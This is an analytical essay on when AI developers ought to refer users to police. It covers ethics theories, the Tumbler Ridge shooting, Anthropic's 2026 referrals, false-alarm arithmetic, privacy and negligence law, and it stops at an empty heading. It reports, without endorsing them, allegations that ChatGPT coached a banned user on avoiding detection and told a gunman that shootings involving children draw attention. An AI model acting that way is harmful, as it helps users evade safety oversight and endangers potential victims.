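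The dispute affected ISO 26000, an international guide to social responsibility. A 2009 draft stated that an organization with more leverage generally has more responsibility to use it. Ruggie wrote to the drafting group to object, and it removed many such passages before the guide came out in 2010. A passage on labour practices still links a high level of influence with a high level of responsibility to exercise it.

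Wood agrees with Ruggie that power is not enough. If it were, he points out, a prosperous Canadian company with no connection to Cambodia would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could. He argues that a company has a duty to use its leverage when four conditions hold:

- It has a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer, either through a relationship with them or because the matter concerns its products or activities.
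- It can make an appreciable difference, alone or with others.
- It can do so at an acceptable cost to itself.
- There is a substantial threat to somebody's human rights.

The connection limits the number of companies that could have the duty, so Wood is willing to ask more of them than of a passer-by. The duty can apply even when no one's life is at risk, and the company may have to bear more than a trivial burden. In one of his examples, a company that makes glue has a stronger duty than other companies to do something about people who inhale it. It only has to make a reasonable effort, since it cannot control whether they stop.

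Wood reports that Florian Wettstein holds that a duty to protect people cannot be derived convincingly from a duty not to harm them, so companies need a separate, positive duty of protection. One possible basis for this duty is the political authority that large multinational companies have acquired. If so, a dominant developer's duties might grow with its power, even for harms that have little to do with its products.

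The disagreement makes little difference when someone misuses the developer's own model. The model helps the colleague prepare the extortion, so the developer is at least close to contributing, and it also has the connection Wood describes, through its product. If the model is a rival's, the developer has no duty under Ruggie's approach unless some business relationship links it to the harm. Wood's conditions would often produce the same result, because competing in the same industry is a weak connection to the rival's customers. Wettstein's argument could require more, but that depends on showing that a company with many users has something like a government's authority over people who use other products.

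### Objections to a duty based on power

One objection is that the duty has no limit. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that the reasons we have to save a child drowning in a pond also give us very demanding duties towards the world's poor. The same reasoning could apply to a developer with a billion users, because it could always prevent one more fraud by adding one more reviewer. Wood answers that the duty requires a connection and only a reasonable effort. He cites Lord Macaulay's example of a surgeon in Calcutta, who has no duty to take the train to Meerut to save someone who is not his patient.

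This answer limits what a developer owes a rival's users, but it does less to limit what the developer owes its own users, because it serves all of them. That limit must depend on cost, and Wood says only that companies should bear a modest cost, or more if the connection is strong. He doesn't give a figure, so a company and its critics can accept the same principle but disagree about whether the company needs fifty reviewers or five thousand.

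Another objection is that holding a company responsible excuses governments from their own duty. BSR gave a similar warning about Facebook in Myanmar. The usual reply is that a company can have a duty to act without reducing the government's duty. For example, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated the responsibility of both highly.

That answers what governments ought to do, but Ruggie also worried about what they would actually do. A government may well put off setting up a regulator if a company appears to be coping. Treating the developer's role as temporary, and requiring the company to assist in ending it, would help keep the government under pressure to take over the work while the company is doing it.

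The most serious objection to such a duty is that it would give the developer power over people who never agreed to it. To prevent misuse, a developer may have to read private conversations, decide who is dangerous and cut people off from a tool they need for work, all without a hearing. Users accept the terms of service, but that is not much like agreeing to be policed, especially if there is no good alternative. A man who sees a child drowning in a pond needs nobody's permission to pull the child out, but he also doesn't have to intrude on other people to do it.

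This objection limits how a developer may prevent harm, but it does not remove the duty to prevent it. A developer needs little authority to stop helping with a crime, because refusing to write a threatening letter is a decision about its own conduct. It needs more justification to search other users' conversations, and still more to pass on someone's name. Wood's condition about cost covers only the cost to the company. The burden on users has to count as well. Otherwise, reading everybody's messages would seem worthwhile as soon as software made it cheap.

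### The same plot on two companies' models

In the first version of the case, the colleague uses the developer's own model. The company can see from its logs how the model helped him, but it may not know whether he would have managed without that help. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry, 2005) examines what people should do when they accept a duty to address harms they have contributed to, but are uncertain about their contribution. Legal systems deal with such uncertainty through rules on who must prove what, and how convincingly.

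A developer could adopt similar rules for itself. Suspending an account for a few days does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the developer could do it on fairly weak evidence. It should want much better evidence before doing something that could lead to an innocent person losing their job or liberty. Because the developer holds the logs, it should not require others to prove what only it can check.

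In the second version, the colleague uses an app built on a rival's model. The bookkeeper sees only the app's name and writes to the best-known AI company. That company has no account to close or logs to read. It did not help with the plot or earn anything from it. A company with 80 percent of all users would be no better able to stop the plot than one with 5 percent, because neither can see into the rival's systems.

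The company now knows about the plot and can tell the bookkeeper whom to contact or offer to forward her report. Either would take a few minutes, so it ought to do one of them. It has no duty to investigate the man. If he were planning to burn the clinic down, however, the ordinary duty of rescue would apply, and the company, like the bookkeeper, would have to make sure that someone able to stop him knew about it.

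| Ground for a duty | The developer's own model | A rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or contribution | Probably, though he might have managed alone | None |
| Fault | Only if the company was careless, for instance by ignoring warnings | None so far; possible if it ignores the report |
| Benefit | His subscription fee, if he pays one | None |
| Ability | Close the account, search logs, change the model | Redirect or forward the report |
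| The clinic's vulnerability to the company's choice | Considerable, unless he can easily switch models | Slight, unless nobody else will pass the report on |
| Responsibility under the Guiding Principles | Yes, through contribution or a direct link | None without a business relationship |
| Wood's morally significant connection | Strong, through the product | Weak |

The two versions do not differ in community, another of Miller's connections, because the clinic in either version could be in the developer's home town or on another continent.

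### The duties in order of strength

If the stakes are the same, a developer's duties are strongest where its own conduct is involved and weaker where it has to influence others. An imminent threat to life can override this order, because even a stranger then has to help. These are moral duties, and legal duties to warn may be narrower or wider. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. To stop contributing. When a developer learns that its model is helping with a crime, it should end that help and correct whatever made it possible. This duty does not depend on what governments or competitors do.
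2. To do what only it can do on its own service. It should read the reports it receives and look for similar misuse, within limits set by cost and by its users' privacy.
3. To use its leverage over business partners. If an app built on its model keeps attracting extortionists, the developer can demand better safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw access. It owes a reasonable effort, since it does not run the app.
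4. To pass on warnings about dangers elsewhere. A developer that learns of a flaw in a rival's model should tell the rival or a coordinator such as CERT/CC. It has little connection to the harm, but sending a warning costs so little that it would need a good reason not to.
5. To help create a public authority that would take over the parts of this work that a company should not do alone, such as setting rules and hearing complaints.

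Helping to create an authority comes last because a developer cannot do it alone and can largely choose how to contribute. It could give lawmakers its records of past incidents, support binding rules that would apply to itself, or lend technical staff to a new regulator. Wood criticizes theories that make companies responsible only for the institutions around them, because such theories draw attention away from the harm itself. A developer that supports a good bill still has to respond to people who write to it about harm, such as the bookkeeper.

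The authority could be something less than a world government. For climate change, Miller proposes an international body that would help set targets, check whether states met them and identify those that didn't. He expects states to mostly comply if they consider the agreement fair and can see that others are complying. Developers could support a similar body for AI, and give it the access it would need to check on them, long before any state would let it impose fines.

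A developer may choose how to help create an authority, but this duty is much stricter in forbidding it to use deceit or intimidation to prevent one. ISO 26000 counts such conduct as irresponsible even when the attempt fails. A company that blocks every proposed regulator in this way is partly responsible for the lack of one, so it can't keep saying that it handles these reports only because nobody else will.

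## Deciding whether to report a user to the police

After closing the account of the bookkeeper's colleague, the developer has to decide whether to make a referral, which means giving the police information about a user without being asked. This differs from answering a police request. Under its published rules for government agencies, OpenAI hands over user data if officers have valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Before a referral, the police may not know there is anything to ask about, so the developer has to make the first judgement itself.

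### From an automated flag to the police

A referral can also begin without a letter, because developers run software that looks for threats in their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the steps that follow:

1. Software flags a conversation. OpenAI uses several tools for this, including blocklists and classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories.
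2. A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, since software can misjudge what someone means.
3. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, investigators assess the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
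5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

The police then decide whether to file the report, visit the user or search the user's home. Most cases end with the ban and never reach the police. OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. In 2025 it said that it does not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

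Anthropic has published less about how it decides. Under its usage policy, it monitors for violations and may warn a user, limit the account or close it. Its privacy policy, in force since September 10, allows it to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). The policy permits referrals but does not commit the company to making them. OpenAI commits to notifying the police above a certain threshold, but it also decides what counts as imminent and credible.

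The planned extortion of the dental clinic probably doesn't meet OpenAI's threshold, which is mainly about violence. OpenAI would close the account but might well not tell the police. Anthropic's wording about property could cover the plan, but the company would be free to do nothing. The bookkeeper should therefore not assume that writing to the developer will alert the police.

### The reports that US law requires

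Child sexual abuse material is the exception to this discretion. US federal law requires online providers that become aware of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to the police. The law does not require providers to search for it, though many do. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*, commits the company to reporting this material, including AI-generated images, as well as attempts to coerce or entice a minor into sexual activity.

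Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, its latest published figure, up from 613 in the first half. Most of the increase may come from new detection methods rather than changes in users' behaviour. For the first half, Anthropic described only hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. By the second half it was also using classifiers, which can find images that nobody has catalogued.

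A duty to report is easier to apply here than to threats. Possessing the image is a crime, and a match with a known image is strong evidence of possession. Someone who writes about shooting people may have committed no crime, and the company has to predict what he will do.

There are also far fewer published figures on threats. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement and does not count the referrals Anthropic makes on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. The company does report that it received about 52,000 appeals against bans in that half-year and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3 percent. A user whom the company wrongly refers to the police has no comparable appeal and may learn of the referral only when officers arrive.

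### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known decision not to refer a user concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed the outline of the case. In June 2025, when she was 17, its software flagged her ChatGPT account and sent it to human review. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

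On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself.

What OpenAI's staff advised in June 2025 is disputed. Survivors, victims' families and the province have filed 41 lawsuits, which courts have yet to decide. OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) mentions two such employees. Soon after the shooting, the Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff had urged a referral.

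Complaints filed in September go further, alleging that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says it is "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision. He also denies that political or public relations considerations played any role. His quoted statements do not make clear whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

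Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) describes some of the conversations, drawing on three unnamed sources and material from Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT history. According to the magazine, she had used her first account to discuss a mass shooting at a shopping mall. After the ban, she opened a second account and told ChatGPT that she had named a real mall but that the scenario was not real. ChatGPT reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged her and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. Outsiders may soon be able to check the magazine's report, since a federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs on December 3, with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

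OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed the second account. The company found that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. The ban may have done more harm than good. Van Rootselaar learned from it that somebody had noticed her, and the company could no longer watch the one account it was monitoring, while nobody who could have visited her learned anything.

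It is much less clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting. According to OpenAI, none of the more than 10,000 messages she sent mentioned the school. US prosecutors allege that from November 2025 she discussed the attack on Discord with a man in Washington State, and that in January she raised the idea of attacking her old school instead of a mall. The man now faces a conspiracy charge. In June, OpenAI could have told the RCMP that a 17-year-old was writing about shooting people in a mall, but if these accounts are correct, it could not have warned the school.

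RCMP officers had already visited the home several times over her mental health. They had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner, reportedly about a month before the shooting. A report from OpenAI might have made them more reluctant to return the guns, although police have said they never seized the main weapon used at the school.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. In her letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds in the company's software. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to the police. She said the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered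 the account today.

The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to relax them before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking old bans against the new criteria. A company that lowers its threshold should do this, because people it decided not to report under the old one may still be dangerous.

The word "imminent" also remains in OpenAI's policy. The attack came eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was not imminent in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could therefore have applied its threshold correctly and still made a decision it now says it would not repeat.

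### Anthropic's referrals in 2026

Four cases from August to December 2026 show what can happen when a company goes to the police. Details of the San Francisco case come from a police report that the San Francisco Standard obtained and that Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, relayed in *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). Asianet Newsable (2026) relays an Israeli newspaper's account of the indictment in Israel, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) draws on South Korean police statements.

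| Place | Date of message | Reported threat | Time until Anthropic made the referral | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | August 14 | User had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | 4 days | No arrest or charge by September 4 | Freedom Bunker |
| Florida | September 26 | To "shoot up" a sheriff's office | At most 4 days | Arrest; felony charge on September 30 | Constantin |
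| Israel | November 12 | To shoot his wife | Not known | Arrest; police seized his handgun; indictment on November 29 | Asianet Newsable |
| South Korea | November 24 | To blow up Anthropic's headquarters | "Immediately", according to police | Home search on December 2 found nothing; no booking, charges under review | IBTimes UK |

The Israeli case is the strongest argument for referrals. The man legally owned a handgun, and his wife told investigators that he had threatened to kill her. She may be safer because Anthropic passed on his messages, although no court has yet convicted him. OpenAI made a similar referral in March, when it reported a Florida man to the FBI after he wrote to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

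The South Korean case looks like a false alarm. The man told police he was angry at Claude's answers and had been swearing at it as a joke. Officers found no explosives and decided he was not dangerous. A police tactical unit stood by during the search, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

The referral was also slow to produce results, even though Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI at once. The FBI had to ask for help from the South Korean police, who had to trace the man's internet address, so the search took place eight days after the message. If he had shipped explosives to California on November 24, officers would have found an empty apartment. In San Francisco the delay was Anthropic's, and it is not clear whether the company took four days to notice the message or to decide what to do about it.

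These cases cannot show how often Anthropic's referrals are right, because they became public through an arrest, a home search or a leaked police report. A referral that an officer closed after a phone call would not have made the news.

### Why most alarms are false

Planned attacks are so rare that even very accurate software will mostly flag people who are not planning one. A calculation shows how large the effect is. Its figures are illustrative, apart from ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that:

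- one user in ten million is planning an attack;
- the software flags 90 percent of those users;
- it also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others;
- human reviewers then refer 80 percent of the correctly flagged users to the police, and 1 percent of the wrongly flagged ones.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | 0.00001% |
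| Flagged by software | 108 | About 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred to the police | About 86 | About 120 | 42% |

The software correctly clears 99.999 percent of harmless users but still produces about 111 false flags for every true one. The reviewers, working from little more than text, dismiss 99 out of every 100 false flags, but more than half of the people they refer are still harmless. The company also misses about 34 of the 120 planners, because the software fails to flag 12 of them and the reviewers dismiss another 22.

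Nobody knows the real values, and small changes in them can greatly change the result. If only one user in 100 million is planning an attack, the share of referrals that are correct falls to about 7 percent. If planners are as common as in the first example but reviewers refer 5 percent of the false flags instead of 1 percent, the share falls to about 13 percent. In April, Mother Jones (2026) reported that only a few attacks involving chatbots had occurred, although threat assessment specialists were seeing more high-risk cases. With so few attacks, a company has little data to check its reviewers' predictions against.

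A company's size does not affect these percentages. A developer with 12 million users and the same software and reviewers would also be right 42 percent of the time, but it would make about two referrals instead of 206. A dominant developer's threshold matters more because a small change in how cautious its reviewers are can result in police visits to hundreds more homes in many countries.

A letter like the bookkeeper's is much better evidence than an automated flag. Among people whose colleagues report them, far more than one in ten million are probably doing something wrong. The bookkeeper can also say whether the man has money troubles or has ever mentioned the clinic. She could be mistaken or have a grudge, but a reviewer can ask her questions, which is impossible with a classifier's output.

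### Privacy and the cost of a false alarm

In the example, the software scans the conversations of 1.2 billion people, and reviewers read those of about 12,000 harmless people. Some of them would be writing thrillers, and others would be describing a personal crisis in a conversation they believed was private. The woman in the Florida case told deputies that she used Claude as a diary, and reportedly denied intending an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*.

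Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* explains that the Florida statute covers a threat only if the user sends it in a way that lets another person view it. If Anthropic's reviewers count as that other person, the company's monitoring may turn an angry diary entry into a felony. The South Korean police are considering a similar question, since the man made his threat to a chatbot and not in public.

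A wrong referral can do damage even if nobody is charged. Officers may search the person's home in front of the neighbours, and an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end in injury or death. OpenAI has argued against referring people too often for this reason. It told the Globe and Mail that young people could suffer "distress" if police turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson PC, lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. The argument is reasonable in general, but it was a weak reason for not reporting Van Rootselaar, whom the police had already visited several times.

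The damage a report can do also depends on the country. A referral to the RCMP or the Israeli police reaches a force that answers to courts. In a country like Myanmar, where the army took part in the violence, the same referral could put a harmless dissident in prison. A company that promises every government a direct contact for referrals would have to decide which governments it trusts.

Monitoring may also make people less willing to talk about violent thoughts, including people whom a calm answer might have helped. Therapists face the same problem, since they too must sometimes break confidentiality. The Tech Policy Lab quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor, as saying that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has an obligation to warn them. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and has perhaps thirty patients, while a dominant AI developer may have a billion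 users.

None of this shows that developers should never report a user to the police. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the US and the European Union already allowed it to give authorities personal data to protect the public. The privacy objection is more persuasive against reading many users' conversations and reporting on weak evidence than against reporting a man who owns a gun and writes that he will shoot his wife.

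### Where to set the threshold

A company could try to work out the threshold from the costs and benefits. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will carry out an attack, *B* the expected benefit of referring someone who would, and *C* the cost of referring someone who would not. The company should then make a referral when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

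If stopping an attack is worth 99 times as much as avoiding a wrongful search, the company should refer anyone who has more than a 1 percent chance of attacking. Such a low threshold seems reasonable given that an attack may kill eight people. If the ratio is 999 to 1, the threshold drops to 0.1 percent. The average flagged user in the example above has a 0.9 percent chance of attacking, so at that ratio the company could skip human review and send all 12,108 names to the police.

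The trouble with this conclusion is that *B* falls as the number of referrals grows. *B* depends on how likely the police are to prevent the attack, and a force that receives over a hundred false reports for every true one will soon stop reading them carefully. *C* also depends on the police, since a polite conversation at the door harms the person much less than a search by armed officers. A developer therefore needs the police to tell it what they do with its reports before it can set a sensible threshold.

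Loosening the standard moderately is easier to defend. Suppose the company tells reviewers to be less strict, so that they refer 95 percent of the real planners instead of 80 percent, and 5 percent of the harmless users instead of 1 percent. It then reports about 16 more planners and 480 more harmless people, or 30 harmless people for each additional planner. Many people would accept that trade-off if the police made discreet enquiries first, but far fewer would if each report led to a raid.

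Requiring a threat to be imminent is harder to justify when the possible harm is very large. OpenAI banned users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons without notifying the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law does not generally require such reports. OpenAI responded that it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk.

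This standard suits a man who says he is driving to the school now. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need months of preparation, and by the time the danger was imminent the police could have very little chance of stopping it. But many people who ask about pathogens are students, novelists or nervous readers of the news, so the share of real planners is probably even smaller than for shootings. A company could deal with both problems by dropping the imminence test for weapons that could kill many people, while still requiring clear signs of intent, such as a question about how to infect a particular building.

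Some responses fall between banning a user and referring them to the police. If OpenAI detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, it can notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April it announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact. Extending these alerts to threats against others would be risky, because the relative who receives the warning may be the intended victim. The Israeli man was allegedly threatening his wife, and Van Rootselaar killed her mother first.

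### Threats against the company

Anthropic was the target in two of its four referrals. Angry users may be more likely to threaten the company whose product annoyed them, or Anthropic may be quicker to report threats against its own staff than threats against strangers. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because Anthropic has not published its criteria or a count of its referrals.

Anthropic has every right to call the police when somebody threatens to kill its employees, but unlike most companies, it also holds the suspect's private conversations and decides how much of them the police will see. In the San Francisco case, it refused to show the police the messages, citing internal policy, according to Boguslaw in The American Prospect. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic told the police the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". That is a broader threat than the reported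 message about the chief executive, and the police could not check whether he had made it without seeing the messages. He later told the San Francisco Standard that he had not been serious. In the South Korean case, Anthropic did send the messages to the FBI.

Boguslaw also reports that Anthropic's security staff track protests near its executives, and that a job advertisement lists activism among the threats a new analyst would investigate. The company told the Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". Boguslaw does not show that Anthropic has used anyone's Claude conversations to monitor lawful protest. But because the same company runs both the security team and the chatbot, its critics have some reason to worry about what they type into Claude.

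When the intended victim is someone else, a company can have a motive not to report a planned attack, because the report may reveal that its own model helped plan it and could embarrass the company. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of roughly this, which OpenAI denies. A company may therefore be too quick to report threats against itself and too slow to report threats against others, even if every reviewer is trying to be fair.

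When a user threatens the company itself, someone outside its security team, and preferably outside the company, could decide whether the messages meet the threshold that applies to threats against anyone else. In an emergency, that person could review the decision afterwards. The company should also give the police the relevant messages and enough of the conversation to show their context. This would reveal more about the user, but a user whose home may be searched is better off if the police have read what he wrote than if they have only the company's summary.

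## What courts can require where no AI law applies

If a developer sets its threshold for calling the police too high and someone dies, the victim's family can sue, usually for negligence. To win, they have to prove that the company owed the victim a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused an injury the law compensates. So far, lawsuits against AI companies have mostly been about whether the company owed any duty at all.

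The common law, the judge-made law of the United States and most of Canada, starts from the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. If a man watches a stranger's child drown in a pond, her parents cannot sue him for failing to help. A few places, including Quebec and Vermont, have changed this by statute. The rule also covers warnings about crime, so a person who learns of a planned crime and tells nobody is not liable to the victim. A developer whose staff read about a planned shooting likewise has no duty to warn anyone unless one of the exceptions applies.

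### Exceptions to the rule

A special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person can create a duty to protect the victim. The leading case began in 1969, when a psychiatric patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. As the legal scholar Anat Lior recounts, the therapist notified the campus police, who held the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most US states now recognize some version of this duty. The therapist had already notified the police, so reporting a threat to them may not always be enough. A developer that reads a man's threat to shoot his wife might also have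 to make sure that somebody warns her.

To use this exception, a plaintiff has to persuade a court that a developer's relationship with its users is enough like a therapist's relationship with patients. Lior finds the comparison appealing because people tell chatbots personal things and most companies already look for alarming conversations. AI companies also have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists. But the companies' reviewers are not clinicians, and even clinicians find violence hard to predict. Many violent messages also name no victim. Van Rootselaar reportedly wrote about a mall, so OpenAI had no particular person to warn in June 2025.

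The exception also applies outside medicine. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But that duty depends on the university's relationship with its students, and OpenAI had no comparable relationship with the people killed in Tumbler Ridge.

Someone who volunteers to protect others may acquire a duty to do it carefully. Suppose the man at the pond jumps in, shouts to the other bystanders that he has the child, and then swims back without her. He may be liable, because they would otherwise have gone in themselves. If careless help injures a third person, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the help increased the danger, that somebody relied on it, or that the volunteer had taken over a duty somebody else owed to the victim.

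This is the exception most likely to turn a developer's de facto responsibility into a legal duty, because no one required OpenAI to scan conversations for threats or employ people to review them. In Tumbler Ridge, reliance would be hard to prove, because neither the police nor the school is known to have expected a warning. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that the ban increased the danger because Van Rootselaar learned from it to hide her intentions. Reliance may be easier to prove in a future case, because OpenAI has since promised Canadian police a direct contact, and officers who get used to its warnings may put less effort into finding threats themselves. They are most likely to rely on a dominant developer, because it has the most users.

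The rule that people have no duty to protect strangers also doesn't cover those who created the danger. A driver who spills oil on a road has to warn the drivers behind. A plaintiff using this exception has to prove that the AI system added to the risk, that a reasonable company would have foreseen such harm, and that the system's contribution made a difference. The developer resembles a bystander if a user only tells the model about a plan, but not if the model improves the plan. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a lawsuit by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University in 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT told the accused gunman that a shooting would get more attention "if children are involved".

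A plaintiff suing over a defective product does not have to prove carelessness. A California court can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff still has to show that the defect caused the injury and that the law counts an AI system as a product. Because the claim does not depend on what the company's staff knew, it could succeed against a developer that does no monitoring. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Michigan Public (2026) that courts should not treat chatbots as defective products. He sees the lawsuits as attempts to regulate speech and worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

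### The claims over Tumbler Ridge

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on September 21. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, they accuse the defendants of negligence, of selling a defective product and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. The private plaintiffs make overlapping claims. Those in the Gebala lawsuit also want the court to order OpenAI to keep out users whose accounts it has closed for violent misuse, Newsday reported.

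Aiding and abetting is probably the hardest claim to prove. In a civil case, plaintiffs generally must show that the defendant knew about the wrong and gave substantial help or encouragement. OpenAI says its staff knew only about Van Rootselaar's first account before the shooting. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her on how to avoid detection. Unless a court decides that a company knows whatever its software has processed, the plaintiffs will have to show that OpenAI's staff knew of the plan while ChatGPT was still helping with it.

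OpenAI asked the court on November 18 to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. As Infobae reported, its lawyers argue that:

- the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers conversations with chatbots;
- the company had no duty to warn the police;
- neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law, so the duty from Tarasoff's case does not apply;
- ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service" and not a product.

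The point about psychotherapists is a good reply to Mark Stacey, a victim's husband, who had relied on the therapist's duty. It does not rule out the other exceptions, because a company can take on a task carelessly or create a danger without holding a licence. The free speech argument could be more damaging. Amy Miller (2026) notes in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that these cases could let American courts settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. Even if they are, the protection would matter more for what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar than for the company's failure to call the police.

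By early December no court had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's order of December 3 concerned only the secrecy of the chat logs. OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but she found it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* quotes the passage). She also called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases", according to CityNews. If the lawsuits are decided on those responses, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it was a bystander.

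OpenAI makes similar arguments over the Florida State shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the Florida court on November 25 to dismiss the amended claims too, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

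### The incentive not to look

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can say that OpenAI knew of a threat because the company employed people to look for one. Lior warns that a legal duty to act on alarming conversations might lead companies to monitor fewer of them, in the belief that they can't be liable for what they don't know. She mentions a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida man, Jonathan Gavalas. His father alleges that Google flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it, a figure the father's lawyers could not have cited if Google had no flagging software.

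The standard reply is that a company can be negligent for not knowing about a danger, since courts also ask what a reasonable company would have known. According to Hindustan Times, the lawyers in the Florida State case claim that either a defect kept ChatGPT from connecting the warning signs or OpenAI never designed it properly to detect such a threat.

This reply is convincing when the developer already has a duty. A manufacturer has to test for foreseeable dangers, and it can't defend itself by saying it never ran the tests. But someone with no duty to rescue strangers also has no duty to look for strangers in trouble. The incentive to stop monitoring is therefore greater when users merely confide in a model than when the model may be helping them.

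Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that begins only after software has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. A court could apply this fairly easily, but a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. It could also protect itself by reporting nearly everyone its reviewers read about, which in the earlier calculation would mean referring about 12,000 harmless people. A company might well prefer this if a murdered person's family can sue for millions and a user who was searched needlessly can claim very little. Courts could discourage understaffing by treating a lack of monitoring as negligent, and discourage over-reporting by making companies compensate people they refer recklessly.

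A developer may also keep quiet for reasons other than fear of liability. The families who sued in April allege that OpenAI's leaders did not alert the police because that would have revealed how many violent conversations ChatGPT was having, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026).

### How courts measure reasonable care

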